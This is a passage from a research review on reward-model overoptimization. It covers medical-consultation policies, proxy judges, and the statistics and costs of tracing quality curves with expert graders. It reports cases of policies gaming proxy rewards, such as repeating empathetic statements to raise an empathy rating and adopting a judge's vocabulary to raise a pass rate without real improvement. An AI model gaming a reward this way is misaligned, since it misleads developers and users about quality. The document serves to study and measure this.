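Giving the judge the reference diagnosis probably helped too, provided that the diagnosis was right. A language model generated *ResidencyRL*'s training cases, and another automated check screened them for clinical errors. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) provides evidence of how much wrong reference answers can matter. It compared a policy trained on a medical benchmark's original answers with one trained on revised answers, about 27% of which were different. On 887 test questions, the first policy reached 62.6% accuracy and the second reached 71.4%. However, the test used the revised answers as the standard, which favors the policy trained on them, and physicians themselves labeled only 50 test instances.

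A third possible explanation is that the models were stronger. Gemini 3.5 Flash started with good medical knowledge, and Gemini 3.1 Pro may have been harder to exploit than the judges in the rubric studies. But a strong judge is unlikely to be enough, because the policy that did badly without the rubric was trained with the better of Mahmoud and colleagues' two judges.

The task may also have left more room for real improvement. The untrained policy rarely asked about patients' work, habits or living situation, and scored 1.31 out of 5 on that part of history-taking, compared with 2.64 for the trained policy. A judge can easily check whether the policy asked such a question, and the answer can change the diagnosis. In a single written reply, by contrast, a policy can often earn points just by adding text.

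Liévin and colleagues tested whether examples could replace the training by adding five of the trained policy's high-scoring consultations to the untrained policy's instructions. The untrained policy's history-taking score rose from 0.40 to 0.52 on a 0-to-1 scale, while the trained policy scored 0.62. This suggests that reinforcement learning taught the policy more than it could copy from a few transcripts, but the scores came from the training judge's rubric and don't explain why physicians agreed with it.

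Some of the contrast could also come from the graders, because physicians might have scored the rubric-trained policies higher than the model judges did. Training of the *ResidencyRL* policy may also have stopped before any decline began.

### Reading high-scoring transcripts every day

A developer can look for exploitation during training without running a full comparison. Lai and colleagues read about 50 high-reward consultations a day while training their policy. Early on, they found it repeating empathetic statements that raised its empathy rating but gave the patient little information. They adjusted the reward to discourage this and report that later reviews confirmed the fix, though they give no counts.

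Reading the high-scoring transcripts is efficient because training reinforces whatever they contain. If a bad habit appears in 5% of them, a random daily sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one example. If it appears in 1%, the chance is about 40% on any one day and 92% over five days, provided the habit persists.

Reviewers must also be able to recognize the problem. Lai and colleagues refer to the reviewers only as "we" and don't say that any of them were physicians. Anyone can notice repeated sympathy, but it may take a clinician to notice a wrong dose in a fluent reply. The reviews produced no scores and no comparison with the untrained policy, so they can reveal signs of overoptimization but can't measure it. The team also changed the reward in response to the reviews, so the policy was optimized against a different proxy in later consultations than in earlier ones.

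Two licensed physicians scored consultations after training. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the policy an average of 4.30, compared with 4.05 for GPT-5 and 4.31 for Baichuan-M2, a medical model with four times as many parameters. But the comparison didn't include the untrained policy, so the scores can't show how much of the quality came from training. They also only weakly support the training judge. Lai and colleagues report a rank correlation of just over 0.24 between the judge's scores and the physicians', compared with 0.52 between the judge's and GPT-4.1's. As with the translation metrics, the proxy agreed more closely with a second model than with the experts.

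## How many expert gradings a curve needs and what they cost

Most studies use a gold model in place of people because human evaluation costs so much, according to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Researchers who want experts to trace an overoptimization curve can cut the gradings per prompt from 64 to about three by carefully choosing which outputs the experts grade. Even then, detecting a small fall in quality can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

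### Choosing the optimization strengths

Two optimization strengths are enough to test whether gains in the proxy score carry over to expert grades. Experts grade outputs from before and after optimization, and the researcher compares the gain in their grades with the gain in the proxy score. Both gains need to be on a common scale, for example in units of each score's standard deviation among unoptimized outputs.

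*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports a proxy gain that did not transfer. A prompt change raised a model judge's pass rate for a production system's reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0% because the outputs adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before.

Detecting a fall requires grading outputs at a minimum of three optimization strengths. Wahi lists four shapes that theory allows for best-of-n: quality can improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Three points can be enough to distinguish these shapes, but only if the middle one is close enough to the turning point. In the HealthBench run that peaked at step 200, checks at only steps 0, 100 and 450 would have shown steady improvement.

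Locating a peak takes more points. For best-of-n it makes sense to multiply n by a constant factor each time, as in 1, 4, 16 and 64, because the KL divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of n.

Extra points also create more chances to be misled by noise. If quality were the same at four strengths and each measurement had a standard error of 0.05, the highest of the four measurements would be about 0.05 too high on average. A researcher who took that point as the peak could report a fall in quality that never happened. Choosing the peak with one set of prompts and measuring the fall with another avoids this.

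Testing a curve's shape requires at least one more point than the formula has coefficients. The best-of-n formula of Gao and colleagues has two coefficients and starts from zero, so it can fit any two later points exactly, and testing it requires at least a third.

### Grading only the winners

Best-of-n saves gradings because the experts only need to grade the outputs that win. Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a prompt, and the proxy scores them, in order, 0.3, −0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.5, 1.4, 0.8 and 1.1. The first answer wins for n = 1 and 2, the third for n = 3 to 5, and the sixth for n = 6 to 8, so three gradings cover all eight values of n.

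The winner changes only when a new answer beats every earlier one. Any of the first i answers is equally likely to be the best of them, so answer number i becomes the new winner with probability 1/i. The average number of gradings needed to trace every n up to N is therefore

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

which is 4.74 for N = 64. Tracing only n = 1, 4, 16 and 64 needs fewer. Moving from 4 answers to 16 changes the winner only if the best of the 16 is among the 12 new ones, which has a probability of 3/4. The same holds for each of the other two steps, so the average is 1 + 3 × 3/4 = 3.25 gradings per prompt.

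| Largest n | Gradings to trace every n | Gradings if n quadruples each time | Gradings of the whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.74 | 3.25 | 64 |
| 1,024 | 7.51 | 4.75 | 1,024 |
| 65,536 | 11.67 | 7.00 | 65,536 |

Gao and colleagues list the winning answer to a riddle at ten values of n from 1 to 30,000. The list contains seven different answers, close to the average of 7.1 that the calculation predicts.

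The saving depends on keeping one ordered pool of answers for each prompt. If the researcher drew a fresh set for every n, nearly every winner would be new and need its own grading. The researcher also needs to set a tie-breaking rule, such as keeping the earlier answer, before seeing any grades if the model judge gives many equal scores.

### When it pays to grade the whole pool

*WebGPT* contains a more precise estimator, which Gao and colleagues also used. It averages over every possible way to draw n answers from a pool of N. There is no need to list the draws, because sorting the pool by proxy score from lowest to highest gives the average directly:

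estimated quality at n = sum over i from n to N of [ C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n) ] × grade of the i-th answer

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n answers from N. The fraction is the chance that the i-th answer wins, which happens when the draw includes it and the other n − 1 answers all come from the i − 1 below it. In the warfarin example, the weights for a draw of two answers are 1/6 for C, 2/6 for B and 3/6 for A. The weighted average of their grades, 6, 9 and 4, is 6.00, as in the earlier table.

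The estimator needs a grade for every answer that could score highest in a sample of n, which for n = 1 means the whole pool. With 64 answers per prompt, that is almost 20 times as many gradings as the 3.25 above. The estimate at n = 1 then averages 64 answers instead of using a single one, but the estimate at n = 64 still uses only the highest-scoring answer, so it is no more precise. The extra grading therefore helps least at large n, where overoptimization is most likely to appear, whereas adding prompts would improve the estimate at every n.

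For intermediate values of n, experts can grade only the highest-scoring answers. At n = 16 in a pool of 64, the top ten carry 96% of the weight, so leaving the rest ungraded would change the estimate little.

The number of gradings matters little when a model does the grading. A gold model could grade all of the roughly one million answers that Aouad and colleagues drew, whereas experts would need to grade only about 1,230 of them to cover every value of n. *WebGPT* graded the pools with a second reward model trained on separate data. This model's predictions matched human preferences well up to n = 64, but the researchers expected them to become too optimistic at larger n, as selection started to exploit the second model's errors too.

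### Fresh answers at every checkpoint

Reinforcement learning doesn't allow this saving, because each checkpoint (a saved version of the policy) writes its own answers, and grading one checkpoint's answers doesn't reliably show how good the next one's are. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) evaluated policies on 2,000 instructions every 300 training steps. In a hypothetical run of 3,000 steps, ten such evaluations would produce 20,000 new answers. At 15 minutes each, experts would need 5,000 hours to grade them.

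Researchers can save all the checkpoints, ask experts to grade a few, and then have them grade more around the apparent peak. With 200 prompts, a four-point curve takes 800 gradings, compared with 650 for best-of-n. The difference is much larger for a detailed curve, because grading 64 checkpoints takes 64 gradings per prompt, while best-of-64 takes 4.74 on average.

Grading also can't remove the variation between training runs, such as the 3.1-point difference between Yang and colleagues' two identical medical runs. A curve from one run describes only that run, however many experts grade it, so a general claim requires grading several runs.

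### How well 400 prompts locate a peak

An invented example shows how precise the measurements need to be. Suppose the true best-of-n curve is

R = d(0.8 − 0.2d)

where d is again the square root of the KL divergence and R is the gain in standard deviations. The peak is at d = 0.8/(2 × 0.2) = 2, or 4 nats, which best-of-n reaches near n = 147.

| n | d | True gain R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
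| 64 | 1.78 | 0.79 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,024 | 2.44 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

The researcher measures the gain on 400 prompts. If grades have a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, the average at each n has a standard error of 1/√400, or 0.05.

Dividing the formula by d gives R/d = a − b·d, which is a straight line with slope −b. Two measured gains, R₁ at d₁ and R₂ at d₂, therefore determine b:

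b = (R₁/d₁ − R₂/d₂) / (d₂ − d₁)

standard error of b = 0.05 × √(1/d₁² + 1/d₂²) / (d₂ − d₁)

The standard error of b is about 0.070 with measurements at n = 4 and n = 64, and about 0.040 with measurements at n = 4 and n = 1,024, mainly because the second pair of points is further apart. Even the better design has a 95% margin of error of 0.08, which is 40% of the true value of 0.2.

The peak's position is even less certain, because it depends on the ratio of a to b. If the gains were measured at n = 4 and n = 1,024 and both happened to fall exactly on the true curve, the 95% interval for the peak would still run from about n = 55 to n = 2,000. With measurements at n = 4 and n = 64, it would run from about n = 25 to more than a billion. The second pair of measurements could show that the curve bends, but not whether quality would peak within any practical number of samples.

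Comparing two points directly is no easier. Quality falls by only about 0.03 between n = 64 and n = 1,024, while the difference between two independent measurements has a standard error of 0.07. The study would have about a 7% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, barely above the 5% chance if there were no fall. Raising the chance to 80% would take about 19,400 prompts.

Selecting from many more answers per prompt is more efficient. Quality falls by 0.26 between n = 64 and n = 60,000, and an experiment with the original 400 prompts would detect this about 96% of the time. The policy would have to write 24 million answers, but experts would still grade only about two per prompt. At the speed Coste and colleagues reported, generating and scoring that many answers would take roughly 1,300 hours on one A100 processor, and a larger policy would take longer. The result would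 show that overoptimization exists on this task, but not that it matters at the selection strengths developers use.

### Three assumptions behind the fit

The calculation assumes that the original policy's average gold score is known exactly. Gao and colleagues could set that average to zero because they had a very large number of scores. In an expert study, people must grade the unoptimized outputs too, and error in the average of those grades affects every gain measured from it. If that average also has a standard error of 0.05, the standard error of b rises from 0.070 to 0.078 for the narrower design and from 0.040 to 0.048 for the wider one.

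The errors at different points were also assumed to be independent. When every point uses the same prompts, the errors are usually correlated, which tends to reduce the number of prompts needed. An unusually hard prompt lowers the grades at both n = 64 and n = 1,024, so its effect cancels out of the difference. If half of the variation in grades came from the prompts, detecting the small fall would take about 9,700 prompts instead of 19,400. For the same reason, one grader should judge all the outputs for a prompt, as in Kovacs and colleagues' translation study.

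The assumed form of the curve has the largest effect on the estimated peak. Gao and colleagues' other formula, R = d(a − b·ln d), was for reinforcement learning, but it can pass through the same two gains at n = 4 and n = 64. It then puts the peak at about n = 26 million instead of 147.

The two formulas predict gains of 0.76 and 0.89 at n = 1,024, so a third measurement there would give some evidence about which is right. With a standard error of 0.05, it would not be conclusive, because the earlier measurements are also uncertain. A researcher with a small budget is better off reporting the measured points with their margins of error than a fitted peak.

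### Comparisons needed for a win rate

Experts who compare outputs in pairs produce win rates, which call for a different calculation. To distinguish a win rate w from 50% with 80% power (an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level), a study needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / (w − 0.5)²

independent comparisons. The 0.25 is the variance of a single win-or-loss result when the two outcomes are equally likely.

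| Win rate | Comparisons needed | Difference in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 14 |
| 55% | 784 | 35 |
| 60% | 196 | 70 |
| 70% | 49 | 147 |

The last column uses the Elo scale from chess ratings. A difference of D points corresponds to a win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)). This is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units, where one point of reward equals about 174 Elo points. The Elo scale lets us compare all of a policy's checkpoints, even if experts never compared some of them directly.

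Precision depends on which checkpoints the experts compare. If they compare each checkpoint only with the next, the errors accumulate. With 784 comparisons per pair, the difference between evenly matched neighbors has a standard error of about 12 Elo points, and the difference across three such steps has one of about 21. Comparing every checkpoint with the original policy avoids this accumulation, but when one side wins 90% of the time, reaching the same precision on the Elo scale takes 2.8 times as many comparisons as when the two are evenly matched. The most efficient way to test whether quality fell is to compare the suspected peak directly with the final checkpoint. The Elo scale also describes each checkpoint with a single number, which fails if experts prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

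In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare models' work with an expert's on tasks from 44 occupations. In one test, the researchers told GPT-5 to check its work more thoroughly and had a GPT-5 judge pick the best of four attempts. They report that better prompting raised the win rate against the experts' work by 5 percentage points.

Detecting such a gain takes more judgments when each version is compared with a common reference, such as the human work, than when the versions are compared with each other. If the win rate against the human work rose from GPT-5's reported 39% to 44%, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that the new version would beat the old one about 55% of the time. A direct comparison would need 784 judgments to detect this. Comparing each version with the human work would take about 1,500 judgments per version, or 3,000 in total, because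 both win rates contain error. However, it would also measure how far the model is from a professional, which a direct comparison can't.

These figures assume that each comparison adds independent information. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons per task for each model, from three outputs with three graders each. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model over 220 tasks, but comparisons on the same task resemble one another. If the correlation between them were 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration, the 1,980 would give as much information as about 580 independent comparisons.

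### Where a second grader helps

Disagreement among experts makes real differences look smaller. The graders in *GDPval* agreed 71% of the time. That rate implies that each would pick the better work 82% of the time, ignoring ties and using the calculation that Dekoninck and colleagues applied to their proof graders. A policy whose outputs were truly better in 55% of pairs would then appear to win only 53.2% of them, and detecting its advantage would take about 1,870 comparisons instead of 784.

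Having two experts grade each output reduces this noise, but grading twice as many prompts once each usually reduces the total error more. Suppose grader noise and differences between outputs each contribute a variance of 1. The average then has a standard error of 0.087 with 200 prompts and two graders per output, and 0.071 with 400 prompts and one grader per output.

A study still needs some double grading to measure how much the experts agree. Grading a tenth of the outputs twice, as in the proof study, would add only 10% to the cost of an expert curve.

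### What published studies say about time and pay

The most useful figures for medicine come from *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench. The team spent about 860,000 yen on about 80 hours of physicians' time, or 10,750 yen an hour (about $72, assuming 150 yen to the dollar). They planned 15 minutes per case for each of two physicians, who checked a rubric of about 13 criteria and graded one model's answer against it. The physicians agreed on 75.6% of the criteria, and their overall scores for the same answer differed by an average of 0.235, on a scale where a perfect answer scores 1.

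Complex professional work takes much longer to grade. In *GDPval*, an expert needed an average of 109 minutes to judge a task the first time, at a cost of $86. Patwardhan and colleagues based this rate of about $47 an hour on median US wages and say it probably understates the market rate for such experienced people. At these averages, one model's 1,980 comparisons would take about 3,600 hours and cost about $170,000. The true figures were probably lower, since a grader who already knows a task can judge further outputs faster.

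Generalist contractors need less time than domain experts. Comparisons for *WebGPT* took about 10 minutes on average, even though the answers came with references and the contractors did not have to research the facts independently. The contractors usually had at least an undergraduate degree but weren't specialists in the questions they judged.

At the low end of pay, *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) reports paying online workers $15 for a study, which the researchers estimate at about $25 an hour. The workers said they were employed full time in the occupation under study, but apparently nobody checked this against a license or an employer, so the rate is a poor guide to the price of verified experts.

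According to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), HealthBench's file for testing model judges contains 60,896 physician grades of 29,511 responses, or about two per response. If we assume, for illustration, that each grade took two minutes, the grading would have taken about 2,000 hours.

### Pricing a small expert curve

Suppose a researcher wants a best-of-n curve for medical advice at n = 1, 4, 16 and 64, with 200 prompts and two graders per answer. The numbers of prompts and graders are invented, and the 15 minutes per grading matches the Japanese plan:

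200 prompts × 3.25 answers × 2 graders × 15 minutes = 325 hours

| Source of the hourly rate | Rate | Cost of 325 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers, *Estimating time spent on work tasks* | $25 | $8,100 |
| Median US wages, Patwardhan and colleagues | $47 | $15,400 |
| Japanese physicians, Hisada and colleagues | about $72 | $23,300 |
| Invented rate for a senior specialist | $200 | $65,000 |

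The time each grading takes can affect the cost as much as the hourly rate does. If each of the 1,300 gradings took as long as a first judgment in *GDPval*, the cost at median wages would be $111,800 instead of $15,400.

Recruiting and training experts adds to the cost. Patwardhan and colleagues required an interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz before experts could take part. In *WebGPT*, every labeler completed about 100 shared comparisons to check their agreement with the researchers, which at 10 minutes each would take about 17 hours per person. For ten experts, that would add 167 hours, or about 50%, to the grading time. Using fewer experts who each grade more would reduce this cost, but the results would depend more on those experts' personal standards.

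The same 325 hours would also cover 400 prompts with one grader each, which by the earlier reasoning gives a more precise curve. Both designs could detect a large gain from selection, but not a fall as small as the one between n = 64 and n = 1,024 in the worked example. With 19,400 prompts, experts would have to grade about 37,600 answers. At 15 minutes each, this would take 9,400 hours and cost about $445,000 at the median US wage or $674,000 at the Japanese physicians' rate.

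Model judges cost far less than experts. Hisada and colleagues list prices from $0.00084 to $0.00586 per criterion for the commercial models they tested. At 13 criteria per answer, grading the 650 answers in the small study would cost $7 to $50. A researcher could use such a judge to draw a rough curve and decide which optimization strengths the experts should grade, as long as the judge is not also the proxy. The peak on this curve may be in the wrong place, so the experts should also grade some answers at strengths on either side of it.
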